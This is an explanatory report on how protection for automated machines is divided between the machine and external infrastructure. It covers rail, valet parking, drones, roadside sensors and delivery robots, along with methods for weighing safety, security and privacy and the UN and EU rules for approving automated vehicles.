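Railways divide the protection between the track and the train. On many lines, a small electric current in the rails holds a relay in the position that allows a green signal. A train's wheels short the circuit, so the relay drops and the signal turns red. A broken wire has the same effect, so this common fault stops trains instead of letting them collide. Under the newer European Train Control System, a trackside centre can radio each train a limit on how far it may go. A computer on the train calculates when the train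 must brake, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. Railways can also set trains to brake if they lose radio contact for too long.

A wrong message is more dangerous than a missing one. In October 2017 a signalling computer on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales restarted and stopped sending temporary speed limits to trains, so the computers on board could not enforce them. The signallers' screen still showed the limits. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that one train approached a level crossing at 80 kilometres an hour, where the limit should have been 30. Nobody was hurt.

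### Parking guided by the garage

Automated valet parking applies a similar division to cars. The driver gets out at the entrance and the car parks itself. ISO 23374-1, the international standard for such systems, lets the garage, the car or both detect obstacles and plan the path. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz put most of this work in the garage at Stuttgart Airport, where the German vehicle authority approved driverless parking in 2022. Sensors in the building locate the car and detect people, a computer plans the path, and the car carries out the commands. Because the sensors are spread around the building, they can detect a child round a bend before the car gets there.

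If a command takes 150 milliseconds to reach the car, the car travels 0.42 metres at 10 kilometres an hour, and 2.1 metres at 50, before it can respond. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits automated valet parking to 30 kilometres an hour, at which the car would travel 1.25 metres during the same delay.

The connection may also fail completely. Suppose the garage sends a message several times a second renewing the car's permission to move, and the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared if it receives no message for 0.3 seconds. At 10 kilometres an hour, the car stops within about 2.1 metres of where it received the last message, so the garage has to keep slightly more than that clear ahead of it. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car would need about 36 metres, which few garages could provide.

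A service that is available 99.9% of the time is unavailable for 8.8 hours a year. If those hours come in one block, drivers may return to find that the garage cannot bring them their cars. If they come as one-second interruptions, there are about 31,500 a year, or 86 a day, and each stops every moving car in the building. A garage owner who quotes only the percentage leaves out how the outages will affect the cars and their owners.

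In a garage, stopping is usually a safe response to either kind of failure. Under the EU rules, a car that has stopped in a minimal risk condition may move again once a person switches it to manual mode and drives it. This doesn't help if the car has no driver's seat. On a public road, stopping could block a whole district, as a fleet's dependence on remote confirmation did during the San Francisco power cut.

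The EU rules allow the car to rely on external sensors, but the information must be available, compatible and secure while the car is using it. They also require the car to avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its direction of travel, a stricter standard than for automated driving in general. Some tests place an object behind a curve and at either end of a ramp to represent the smallest road user the system can detect. Until March 2026, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each fully automated type a year in the EU. The European Commission has lifted that limit for valet parking first because the technology was ready for large-scale use.

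### Drones, from locked zones to warnings

Drones have no track or fence, so protection depends on information about where they may fly. *Geofencing* compares a drone's position, determined by satellite navigation, with a map of restricted zones. The map comes from outside the drone, and the drone's own software enforces the restrictions.

For more than a decade, DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, used geofencing to stop its drones from taking off in or entering zones around places such as airports, unless the pilot obtained an unlocking code. In January 2025 it replaced these no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, having made a similar change in much of Europe a year earlier. DJI argued that the operator should bear final responsibility, and that American regulators had never required geofencing. It added that remote identification now made rule-breakers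 easier to catch, and that geofencing had delayed authorised pilots, including emergency services.

The last reason is a good one, since a fire brigade should not have to wait for a manufacturer's permission to fly. But a warning is less help to pilots who don't know the rules or dismiss it without reading it, and a lock helps those pilots most. Brendan Schulman, formerly DJI's head of policy, criticised the change and said there was substantial evidence that geofencing had improved aviation safety. Locks can also create false confidence. Days before the announcement, a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. The pilot's lawyers later said he had relied on the drone's geofencing, which had failed.

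*Remote identification* works more like a number plate. The American rule requires most registered drones to broadcast their identity and position, along with the position of the pilot or take-off point. The broadcast helps the police find a careless pilot only where somebody has a receiver, and it does not keep the drone away from aircraft. It therefore contributes more to liability than to collision avoidance.

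Traffic management can prevent conflicts between drones before they take off. In airspace that a European government designates as *U-space*, drone operators have to use digital services that identify drones, supply maps of restrictions, authorise flights and report nearby traffic. Each operator submits where and when its drone will fly, and the service checks for overlaps with other flights. This protects drones from one another as long as they follow their plans. It doesn't protect them from birds or drones that aren't connected to the service, so each drone still needs its own way to avoid collisions.

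### Sensors beside the road

Roadside equipment could warn the taxi about the woman behind the van. Suppose a camera across the street detects her 3 metres from the taxi's path, walking towards it at 1.4 metres a second. She will reach it in 2.1 seconds. After a 150-millisecond delay, the taxi has about 2 seconds left. At 30 miles an hour it would travel 27 metres in that time, and it can stop in 25, so the warning would come just in time.

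The company might then be tempted to drop the taxi's 15-mile-an-hour limit beside parked vehicles. If it does, the woman's safety depends on the camera, and the taxi must restore the limit immediately whenever the camera or the connection fails. If it keeps the limit, the camera adds protection but, despite its cost, does not make journeys faster. Safety engineers should prefer to keep the limit on public roads. An external message should be able to make the taxi more cautious, but not make it ignore a danger that its own sensors detect. Otherwise a forged "all clear" could kill someone, whereas a forged warning would at worst block traffic.

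China has gone furthest with this approach. In July 2024 its government chose 20 cities and groups of cities for trials of "vehicle-road-cloud integration", in which roadside sensors and city computing centres exchange data with vehicles. Beijing planned to spend about 9.9 billion yuan on a project covering some 6,050 junctions, or roughly 1.6 million yuan per junction. China also gave the negotiators of the new UN rules data from vehicle-infrastructure trials, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026). Such data can be useful for writing vehicle rules, but researchers would have to compare similar junctions with and without the roadside equipment to establish how many crashes it prevents.

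### What changes with the location

| | On board | In external infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Wherever the machine goes, within view of its sensors | Only the equipped area, but including hidden corners |
| Common failures | One software fault can affect every machine of that type | One outage can affect every connected machine on the site |
| Attack surface | Sensors, suppliers' software and the update channel | These, plus radio links, roadside cabinets and servers |
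| Cost | Rises with the number of machines | Rises with the number of sites |
| Updating | Every machine needs the new version | One update reaches all users, including a bad one |
| Control | Mostly the manufacturer or fleet company | Mostly the site owner or public authority |

For *safety*, the best location depends on how quickly the protection has to act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) originally distinguished operational functions, which take milliseconds, from tactical functions, which take seconds. Braking for a person who has just stepped out is operational and, on a public road, should stay on board the vehicle. Choosing a lane before a closed road leaves more time, so outside information can help and is less dangerous if it arrives late.

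More connections usually weaken *security*, although a site operator can repair a vulnerable server without recalling any cars. The table understates the risk to *privacy*. A garage with its own cameras may need fewer cameras on the cars, but it films every visitor, including those who park their own cars. Roadside cameras at thousands of junctions would let one operator follow people across a city. Pseudonymous credentials make it harder to track a car by its messages, but they don't stop a camera from recording its number plate.

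An outside record can improve *explicability* because an investigator can compare it with the manufacturer's. The clocks have to agree, however, because a half-second difference would put almost 7 metres between the two recorded positions of a car travelling at 30 miles an hour. *Manageability* also improves if a city can close a street to every company's taxis with one message, but a mistaken message would affect all of them too. Shared protection leaves more companies to argue over *liability* than on-board protection does, because the infrastructure operator becomes a possible defendant.

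### What the UN rules allow a vehicle to assume

The new UN rules on automated driving do not prohibit the use of external signals. Under the Global Technical Regulation, the safety case must show that the automated driving system can safely perform the entire driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Proposed guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, would let the manufacturer include information from outside the vehicle in its system description if it uses that information to meet a requirement, and add details of wireless links.

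A signal that an ADS is permitted to use may not always be available. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group lists connectivity among the subjects that the first versions of the rules did not address. Connectivity had come up during the negotiations, and GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a German proposal from December 2025 to clarify the management of signals from other systems. For now, the rules appear to give no figures for the availability, delay or accuracy that an ADS may assume. A manufacturer has to state its own assumptions and show that the vehicle remains safe when they fail.

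The European Commission similarly requires applicants for approval to describe any off-board infrastructure the system needs, and counts connectivity problems among the critical scenarios used to assess it.

The proposed UN guidance explicitly allows one kind of outside help. An ADS must have a strategy for responding to instructions from police and other road-safety staff, such as an order to pull over. The manufacturer may meet this requirement by providing remote intervention or letting the officer drive. The software then doesn't have to recognise every gesture, but the vehicle's behaviour again depends on whether somebody responds.

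### Who pays and who certifies the interface

The best evidence for self-sufficient vehicles is Waymo's record. Its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and they do not depend on special sensors at every junction. They do use detailed maps and remote assistance, so they still depend partly on outside services. Newer designs, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task, may reduce this dependence. According to a Japanese paper for the UN working group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, these systems rely less on high-definition maps, which lowers the cost of entering a new city.

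Supporters of shared infrastructure reply that a vehicle's own sensors cannot see through obstacles such as a van. ERTICO (2026), a European partnership for connected transport, argues that an ADS does not operate in isolation and that fast, reliable links between vehicles and their surroundings are critical. Its partners include telecoms companies that would profit from such links, but some hazards do lie outside any on-board sensor's view. Waymo's record shows that vehicles can drive more safely than people do without roadside sensors, but it cannot show how many of the remaining crashes those sensors would prevent.

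Funding the infrastructure is harder than developing the technology. Suppose it costs £200,000 to equip a garage to guide self-parking cars, while sensors that let a car park itself without the garage's help cost £1,000 per car. Equipping the garage is cheaper once more than 200 cars use it. But if drivers want the service in five garages, the break-even point rises to 1,000 cars, and the garage owners have to invest before those cars exist. Carmakers also have little reason to fit the radios this service needs until there are garages that offer it.

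Public roads have the same problem on a larger scale. In 1999 the American communications regulator reserved 75 megahertz of radio spectrum for road-safety messages. So few cars and junctions used it that in 2020 the regulator reassigned 45 megahertz, mostly to wifi. A government can break the deadlock by paying for the equipment, as Chinese cities are doing, but taxpayers lose the money if carmakers rely on their own sensors instead. European governments need not take that risk, since the 2022 EU regulation does not oblige them to designate areas, routes or parking facilities for automated vehicles.

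A garage owner is better placed than a city to provide external protection because it can charge for parking, limit speeds and choose which cars to admit. External protection therefore makes most sense as the main safeguard on sites that one organisation controls, such as garages, mines, factories and railways. On an open road, the vehicle should be able to reach a safe state without external protection.

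Somebody must also certify that a particular car and garage work together. If ten carmakers use 100 garages, there are up to 1,000 combinations to check. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer alone is responsible for compliance, whoever operates the parking service. Its safety management system must include arrangements with the other organisations involved, such as contracts and clear interfaces. This gives the approval authority one company to hold to account, but that company may not own the sensors or control when the garage updates its software.

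Authorities could instead approve the garage equipment separately, as they do with tyres and lights. In an October 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, British officials considered separate approval for the ADS itself. Separate approval would avoid repeated assessments for different vehicle types, but the officials found it hard to split the requirements. They also warned that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Approving garage equipment separately would raise the same difficulties.

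An assessor could still approve the car and the garage separately if the interface between them were narrow, such as a standard permission to move that expires after 0.3 seconds. The assessor could test the car with a simulated garage and the garage with a simulated car, then test a sample of real cars and garages together. The tests should include late, missing and forged messages, and genuine messages that misplace the car by 2 metres. A car with no sensors of its own could not detect that position error, so the garage would need a second, independent way to locate the car.

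## Judging the six properties together

Moving a camera from a car to a lamp-post can improve safety but weaken privacy. A company that assesses each property separately may notice the conflict late or not at all. Topcu and colleagues warn that putting off work on safety, security or privacy may undermine progress on the other two.

### Support, conflict and shared components

One property can support another. A pavement delivery robot that accepts only commands with its control room's digital signature is more secure, and also safer because a stranger cannot drive it into the road. The support may not be mutual. A softer bumper makes the robot safer but no harder to hack.

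Properties can also conflict. The standard example is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, reviewed 14 modelling methods and tried the door example in each where possible. In one method, engineers write requirements as logical rules, such as "open the door whenever there is a fire" and "keep it shut whenever there is a burglar". Both rules can hold only if a fire and a burglary never coincide, which is unrealistic, and a burglar can also set off the fire alarm on purpose. A bar that opens the door only from the inside removes most of the conflict, so engineers should look for a better design before deciding which property to sacrifice.

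Two properties may also depend on the same component. A robot uses its clock to date the entries in its event log and to check whether a security certificate has expired. If the clock jumps a year ahead, the robot may reject genuine commands and leave investigators a misleading record. The security team and the people responsible for the log could each assume the other had tested the clock.

### Joint hazard analysis

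Nancy Leveson's *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even if every component works. She and William Young extended it to security, and others later extended it to privacy, as *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) describes.

For the delivery robot, analysts would start with the losses they want to prevent, such as an injured pedestrian or a leaked video. They then diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. For every command, they consider what would happen if it were missing, mistimed, too strong or given in the wrong situation. "Move forward" is dangerous if there is glass ahead, or if the command arrives two seconds late. Finally, they look for causes, such as reflections, a slow network or a forged message. The analysis produces constraints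 and the scenarios that led to them. For example, the robot might have to ignore any command more than half a second old, which protects against both a slow network and an attacker who replays an old message. Analysts would examine privacy the same way and find that "start video" is harmful when the robot needs no help.

Carmakers already have to analyse hazards and threats under separate standards. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) proposes combining the two analyses for the perception software of automated cars. Both analyses start from the same description of the system and its surroundings, and they produce safety goals and security goals that engineers can compare. Suppose the robot's safety goal is that an operator can stop it within two seconds, but its security goal requires the operator to enter a code first, which takes 20 seconds.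 Comparing the goals reveals the conflict, and engineers could resolve it by having operators log in at the start of a shift instead.

Software can do some of this comparison. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) mentions a method that combines STPA with American guidance on security risks and automatically checks pairs of constraints for conflicts. The method can find conflicts only between constraints that somebody has written down.

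In 1999 David Eames and Jonathan Moffett warned against merging safety and security analyses, because a unified approach could reduce developers' understanding of the system and hide the conflicts it was meant to resolve. Developers can avoid most of this danger by keeping separate lists of safety and security goals, based on a shared description of the system.

### Assurance cases for several properties

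A multi-concern assurance case extends the structure of a safety case to several properties. RISE, a Swedish research institute, helped build one for a positioning component that automated vehicles could use. The case had to show that the component was both functionally safe and secure against cyberattack. The safety and security arguments in such a case depend on each other. For example, accuracy tests support a safety claim only if an attacker cannot feed the component a false satellite signal. Encryption supports security, but it must not delay the position data too much.

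Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, go further and consider whether using a machine is ethically acceptable. Under their template, PRAISE, a use is acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the machine. They illustrate it with an imaginary robotaxi service.

The company first identifies everyone affected, including passengers, pedestrians, residents and human taxi drivers. It then fills in three tables, one for each group's benefits, one for its remaining risks, and one for any limits on that group's autonomy, such as being unable to stop a malfunctioning taxi. The risks include those to privacy and security.

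The tables provide the material for an argument about fairness. No group may bear risk without benefit, so taxi drivers who lose their work would need retraining or other compensation. The service must not entrench existing inequalities, for example by being unusable for disabled passengers. Engineers and affected people then discuss the remaining concerns, comparing their intuitions with ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the service until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. The philosopher John Rawls called this way of reasoning *reflective equilibrium*.

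PRAISE makes it hard for a company to hide a badly affected group behind a good average. It helps less with measurement, because Porter and colleagues do not settle how to measure the importance of a benefit, or whether any level of psychological harm or lost privacy is tolerable. They also leave responsibility to a separate argument, so a company using PRAISE would still have to deal with liability separately. Their paper describes a conceptual model and leaves trials on real systems to later work.

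### How well the joint methods work

Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, tried three methods on Revolt, a three-metre model of a planned autonomous ship. One was STPA with its security extension. Another, FMVEA, covers how each component could fail or be attacked. The third, CHASSIS, starts from how people use and misuse the system.

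FMVEA mostly found problems with single components, such as a jammed wireless connection. STPA found more hazards arising from interactions, such as a route being set while the dock has refused permission because other ships are leaving. CHASSIS was good at finding dangerous sequences of events, such as an operator sending commands before completing the security checks. STPA could miss badly encrypted stored data, because that flaw need not lead to an unsafe command. A team that relied on STPA alone for a delivery robot might overlook weak encryption in the robot's video archive.

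Torkildson and colleagues concluded that FMVEA can take less time than STPA or CHASSIS, but the hours they recorded hardly support this, adding up to 78 for FMVEA, 82 for STPA and 82.5 for CHASSIS. The FMVEA analysis also covered only the on-board computer. They used FMVEA first, so that experience may have helped with the other two. They considered none of the three methods sufficient for a machine that learns.

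*A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* (Carreras Guzman, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used two independent teams, each applying a different method to a conceptual autonomous ship, so that neither analysis would influence the other. The study compared the methods on completeness and effort and recommended combining them. With only one team per method, however, it is hard to separate the quality of the method from the skill of the team.

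The only controlled experiment among these studies tested safety alone. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and a collision-avoidance system. STPA led to a wider variety of safety requirements than two older techniques, but took inexperienced analysts longer.

Evidence from industry covers more systems but consists largely of practitioners' opinions. AMASS, the European project behind the positioning case, tried its assurance tools in 11 industrial case studies across five fields. Practitioners saw benefits, but the tools were hard to use and did not work well together. Kolb and colleagues found no large case study of joint safety and security modelling, and the biggest example they list has only 24 logic gates. They also found no measure designed specifically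 for the interaction between safety and security. None of these studies tested whether analysing the two together led to fewer accidents or break-ins.

### Should a delivery robot have a live video link?

Suppose a company runs 100 delivery robots on a city's pavements. When a robot gets stuck, it waits for a field worker. The company wants to add live video so that a remote operator can look through the robot's cameras and steer it.

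The main *safety* gain is that an operator could quickly move a robot that has stopped on a road crossing. Existing services rely on this kind of help. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that robots in Seoul covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. On a one-kilometre delivery, the remaining 0.8% is eight metres, about the width of a two-lane street. The figure leaves out waiting time, because a stuck robot covers no distance.

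But operators can cause accidents too. *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), republished by the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, describes two crashes in Chicago that March. A Serve Robotics robot went through the glass of a bus shelter after three sensors failed at once. Two days later, a Coco Robotics robot hit another shelter. Its sensors had trouble detecting the glass in dull light, and a remote operator chose to steer through the shelter. An operator who sees the street through the robot's cameras is therefore a poor back-up for those cameras. An ultrasonic sensor would be more independent, because sound does not pass through glass.

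The link weakens *security* because an intruder who took it over could watch the street and drive the robot. In *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Commercial Indoor Delivery Robot Systems*, Alshammari, Luo and Chen (2024) consider attacks on the security, safety and privacy of this kind of machine together.

The effect on *privacy* depends on when the link is open. If each robot works ten hours a day and passes 200 people an hour, continuous video would show operators 2,000 passers-by per robot per day. If the link opens only when the robot needs help, say 12 times a day for two minutes each, operators would see about 80, or somewhat more if robots tend to get stuck in crowds. Whether to store the video is a separate decision. *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025) describes a research robot in Stockholm that stores no raw images or video.

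Two lawsuits filed in Chicago in October 2026 show the legal risk. Oberoi reports in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies* that customers accuse Coco and Serve of scanning their faces and hands without the written consent that Illinois law requires. Both companies deny it. Neely (2026) notes in *Delivery robots need consent and trust, not only cameras* that one suit alleges remote operators could watch deliveries live. The law allows damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, so one negligent violation for each of 1,000 customers would cost $1 million.

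For *explicability*, a record of the video and the operator's commands could show whether a person or the software steered the robot into the glass. The company would need to keep at least a short clip of each incident.

*Manageability* improves if operators can free most stuck robots remotely. In Seoul, interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of the original rate, and one operator now supervises more than 20 robots instead of two or three. No one can watch 20 videos at once, so the robots must recognise when they need help. *Attune* (2026), a paper on a tool for studying robot operators' attention, adds that badly designed interfaces can overload operators and misdirect their attention.

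The link also changes people's duties and therefore *liability*. The company becomes responsible for operators' training, workload and response times. After its crash, Coco told its operators never to drive through a bus shelter, even if the way looked clear. Operators may also handle evidence. 404 Media's *Serve Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD* describes a case in which an employee sent video to the Los Angeles police months before the company responded to a subpoena. Later emails identify the employee as the robot's remote driver. A company needs a rule about who may release footage, and its operators need to know that rule.

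The robot should probably have the link, as long as it opens only when the robot needs help and the robot's own collision avoidance stays on while the operator steers. The robot should also have a separate way to detect glass, or at least slow down near bus shelters, as Serve's robots now do. The case for the link would be weaker in a small pedestrian area where a field worker could reach any robot within a minute or two.

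### Two designs and two sets of weights

The company must choose between two versions of the link. With the *open link*, operators receive video all the time and can step in before a robot asks. The company stores this video for a month. With the *closed link*, video starts only on request, and the company keeps only clips of incidents. The scores below are invented and run from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

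| Property | Open link | Closed link | Company's weights | Residents' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 8 | 6 | 30% | 30% |
| Security | 5 | 7 | 10% | 20% |
| Privacy | 3 | 8 | 10% | 30% |
| Explicability | 9 | 6 | 15% | 5% |
| Manageability | 9 | 6 | 25% | 10% |
| Liability | 8 | 6 | 10% | 5% |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives the open link 7.6 and the closed link 6.3 under the company's weights. Under the residents' weights, the open link gets 6.05 and the closed link gets 6.8. The ranking reverses even though both groups agree on every score and give safety the same weight.

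Equal weights would not be neutral, because the result depends on how the company divides up the properties. With six equally weighted properties, the open link leads by 7.0 to 6.5, partly because the same stored video raises its score for both explicability and liability. If the company merged those two into one property called "evidence", the lead would shrink, even though neither design had changed.

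### Minimum thresholds

A weighted score allows a gain in one property to make up for any loss in another. Safety and privacy have equal weight for the residents, so raising the closed link's privacy score from 8 to 10 would cancel out a fall in its safety score from 6 to 4. But if the robot breaks a pedestrian's hip, not having filmed other people does not help the pedestrian. A collision risk above the level that the law or the city accepts remains unacceptable however well the company protects privacy.

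Thresholds prevent this exchange. Suppose the city allows at most two injuries per million deliveries and requires images of passers-by to be deleted within a day unless they show an incident. Neither design is then acceptable, although the weighted scores produced a winner both times. The open link causes one injury per million deliveries but stores video for a month, and the closed link meets the privacy limit but causes three injuries per million.

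The company can then improve both designs by deleting the open link's video after a day and giving the closed link's robots ultrasonic sensors, which cut injuries to 1.5 per million deliveries. Both designs now pass these thresholds. Suppose they also meet minimum standards for the other four properties, such as a complete log of operators' commands and help within two minutes.

Next, the company should discard any design that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. Neither design can be ruled out this way, so somebody has to compare the differences directly. If each robot makes 20 deliveries a day, the fleet makes 730,000 a year. Compared with the open link, the closed link would lead to about one more injury every three years but show operators 192,000 fewer views of passers-by every day. People can argue sensibly about that choice, but few could say what a difference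 of 0.75 points on a weighted scale is worth.

Thresholds still require value judgements. The improved closed link would fail if the limit were one injury per million deliveries instead of two. A strict limit of two also rules out a design with 2.1 injuries per million, even if it is far better than its rivals in every other way. Somebody also has to decide how much proof is enough. Demonstrating a rate below two per million with 95% confidence would take 1.5 million deliveries without an injury, by the same arithmetic as for fatal crashes, or about two years for this fleet. Weighted scores remain useful as a final check. If one of the acceptable designs scores highest under every set of weights that anyone seriously proposes, there is little reason to choose another.

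### Who should settle disagreements

*Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists from 11 countries. The participants considered whether acceptable risk should reflect public opinion, expert judgement, political considerations or the views of people who deal directly with the system.

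Who should decide depends on what people disagree about. If the company and its critics dispute the injury rate, independent engineers should examine the data. If they agree on the rate but not on whether it is tolerable, a public body accountable to the pedestrians at risk should set the thresholds. The company can reasonably choose among designs that meet them, as long as it publishes its reasons.

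Chicago's elected representatives have the final say on its robot trial, which will end in May 2027 unless the City Council acts. A resident started a petition to pause the trial until a public hearing is held. Hearings tend to attract people with time and strong opinions, so the council would also have to seek out blind pedestrians, wheelchair users and delivery workers.

Porter and colleagues warn that the loudest and wealthiest parties must not dominate the discussion. They suggest that participants could imagine not knowing their own position in society. This may make people fairer, but it does not guarantee agreement. If participants cannot agree, the public body should decide and record the objections, which may show where to look first for harm.

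### Reassessing all six after a change

Torkildson and colleagues note that analysts have to update STPA and FMVEA results whenever the design changes. The same applies to a judgement about all six properties. A company could use this procedure:

1. Write down what has changed, including software, sensors, speed, routes, staffing, suppliers and uses of data.
2. Find every claim in the assurance case that depends on something in that list.
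3. Mark each of the six properties as better, worse, unchanged or unknown, and give a reason, even for "unchanged".
4. Repeat the joint analysis for the affected commands and data, and look for new conflicts.
5. Collect evidence wherever the mark is "worse" or "unknown", and justify any reuse of old results.
6. Check every threshold, then compare the new version with the old one, which may still be the better choice.
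7. Have a named person accept, restrict or reject the change and specify which results would reverse it.

A recent update to Serve's robots would need all seven steps. In December 2026 the company replaced hand-coded navigation rules with a learned model. Rojas reports that supervisors intervened a third less often in the early rollout and speeds in difficult, crowded places rose by more than 50%.

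The effect on safety is unknown without more detail. If the robots now hit people at one and a half times the old speed, the energy of the impact is 2.25 times as great, but if they only spend less time waiting, that energy may not have changed. Security needs to be reassessed because an attacker could now tamper with the model or its training data. Fewer interventions should mean less live viewing, which helps privacy unless the company collects more video to train the model. Explicability probably gets worse, since engineers can no longer identify the rule that made a robot turn. Operators have fewer requests to handle but also less practice, so manageability could improve or worsen. For liability, the company has to record which model each robot was running at the time of any accident.

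A change in staffing alone should also trigger the procedure. When an operator in Seoul goes from supervising three robots to 20, a robot stuck on a crossing may wait longer for help, even if the software is the same.

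## How regulators approve, monitor and withdraw systems

Even when a company reassesses its own road vehicles after every change, most governments want somebody else to check its work. They disagree about who should do this and whether it should happen before or after the vehicles go on public roads.

### Two UN texts with nearly the same requirements

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules voted twice on automated driving systems, because two overlapping groups of countries belong to separate treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote and unanimously adopted what is now UN Regulation No. 185. In the other vote, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the same rules to a 1998 agreement as Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26.

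The two texts have different legal effects. Regulation 185 provides for *type approval*, in which a national authority approves a vehicle design before sale and other participating countries accept its decision. It should enter into force at the end of January 2027, but a country can notify the United Nations that it does not intend to apply it from that date. GTR 26 has formally existed since the vote, but it does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), parties to the 1998 agreement should start that process or explain in writing why they cannot adopt the text. Some of these countries have no approval authority, which probably explains why a June amendment summarised by GlobalAutoRegs replaced that term with "assessment" in one paragraph of the GTR.

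A guidance document for both texts, dated 13 November 2026, went to the forum's session the following week, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Its purpose, according to an earlier draft, was to explain the requirements without adding obligations. The forum may adopt it too late for the first applicants, who will probably have to prepare their evidence with unfinished guidance.

### An application under Regulation 185

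Suppose the driverless taxi's manufacturer applies to a European approval authority in February 2027. The authority audits the company's *safety management system*, the processes and responsibilities for finding and dealing with hazards from the first design until the last taxi leaves service. An auditor might pick a near miss from the previous month and trace it from the taxi's log to the engineer who investigated it and the manager who decided what to do. If nobody can say who made that decision, the company isn't following the system it has documented.

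The authority also examines the safety case, which must show that the taxi poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. The requirements behind it are broad. For example, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The draft sets no numerical limits and prescribes no technology, so the manufacturer must propose and defend its own targets.

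The authority next reviews the test evidence. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes the relevant paragraphs. The manufacturer must explain how it identified normal, critical and failure situations, and which metrics and targets it used to judge whether its tests cover the ODD. The authority then considers virtual, track and road tests together. The taxi's maker might have simulated thousands of pedestrians in dark coats and tested the taxi's brakes on a wet track. If no test combined a dark coat with wet tarmac, the maker has to close that gap or justify it.

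Miles driven are evidence of how often the taxi crashes, even if they don't show which situations it met, so Foretellix goes too far in concluding that they are not evidence. Coverage also has a weakness, because the maker chooses the categories. Four tests can cover 100% of the combinations of two kinds of light and two kinds of weather, but the same tests cover only 20% if the maker lists four kinds of light and five kinds of weather.

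The authority can also ask for demonstrations or run confirmatory tests. A few track trials can help check the manufacturer's other evidence, though they can't establish a low failure rate. If the simulator predicts that the taxi will stop 3 metres short of a dummy, but it stops half a metre short on the track, the authority has reason to doubt thousands of simulated results.

After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report "critical and significant occurrences" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Suppose that after four months it reports two collisions with pedestrians on unlit crossings. The authority can demand an investigation and a correction. It can also withdraw the approval if the taxis no longer meet the regulation. Withdrawal stops further sales under that approval, but taking the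 existing taxis off the road usually requires a separate national power, such as a recall or a traffic ban.

Under Article 4 of the 1958 agreement, another country that finds the taxis do not conform must alert the authority that approved them, which must ensure that the manufacturer corrects the fault. Until the fault is corrected, the country can ban the sale and use of the taxis on its territory.

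### Who judges the evidence elsewhere

The *European Union* has had its own approval scheme since 2022. Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that serve a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed points and cars that park themselves. National authorities, or the test companies they appoint, assess the evidence. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk here as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This gives assessors a clearer comparison than the UN text does, but doesn't make the risk easier to measure. The Commission has repeatedly had to clarify the scheme, with guidance in 2024 and additions on safety management, remote management and, most recently, the tests that authorities carry out themselves (European Commission, 2025).

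An automated taxi with EU approval is still subject to national traffic rules, and few member states have rules that allow highly automated vehicles on their roads, according to an answer published by EFA (2026). Sweden's transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, also sees a need for national rules on traffic, liability and use alongside EU approval.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will add a second decision, authorisation, to type approval. The Secretary of State can attach conditions to the authorisation and later fine the responsible company, order it to put matters right, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs* proposed an in-use regulator that would look for trends in manufacturers' periodic reports and act against the manufacturer or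 operator when it found a breach. The full scheme has not started, so it is not yet known how readily ministers will use these powers.

In the *United States*, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA generally intervenes afterwards by investigating defects and requiring recalls. No federal standard tests how well an automated system drives. American law requires such standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a safety case that an assessor has to judge as a whole. Sidley expects that the United States "almost certainly" will not copy the GTR into its regulations.

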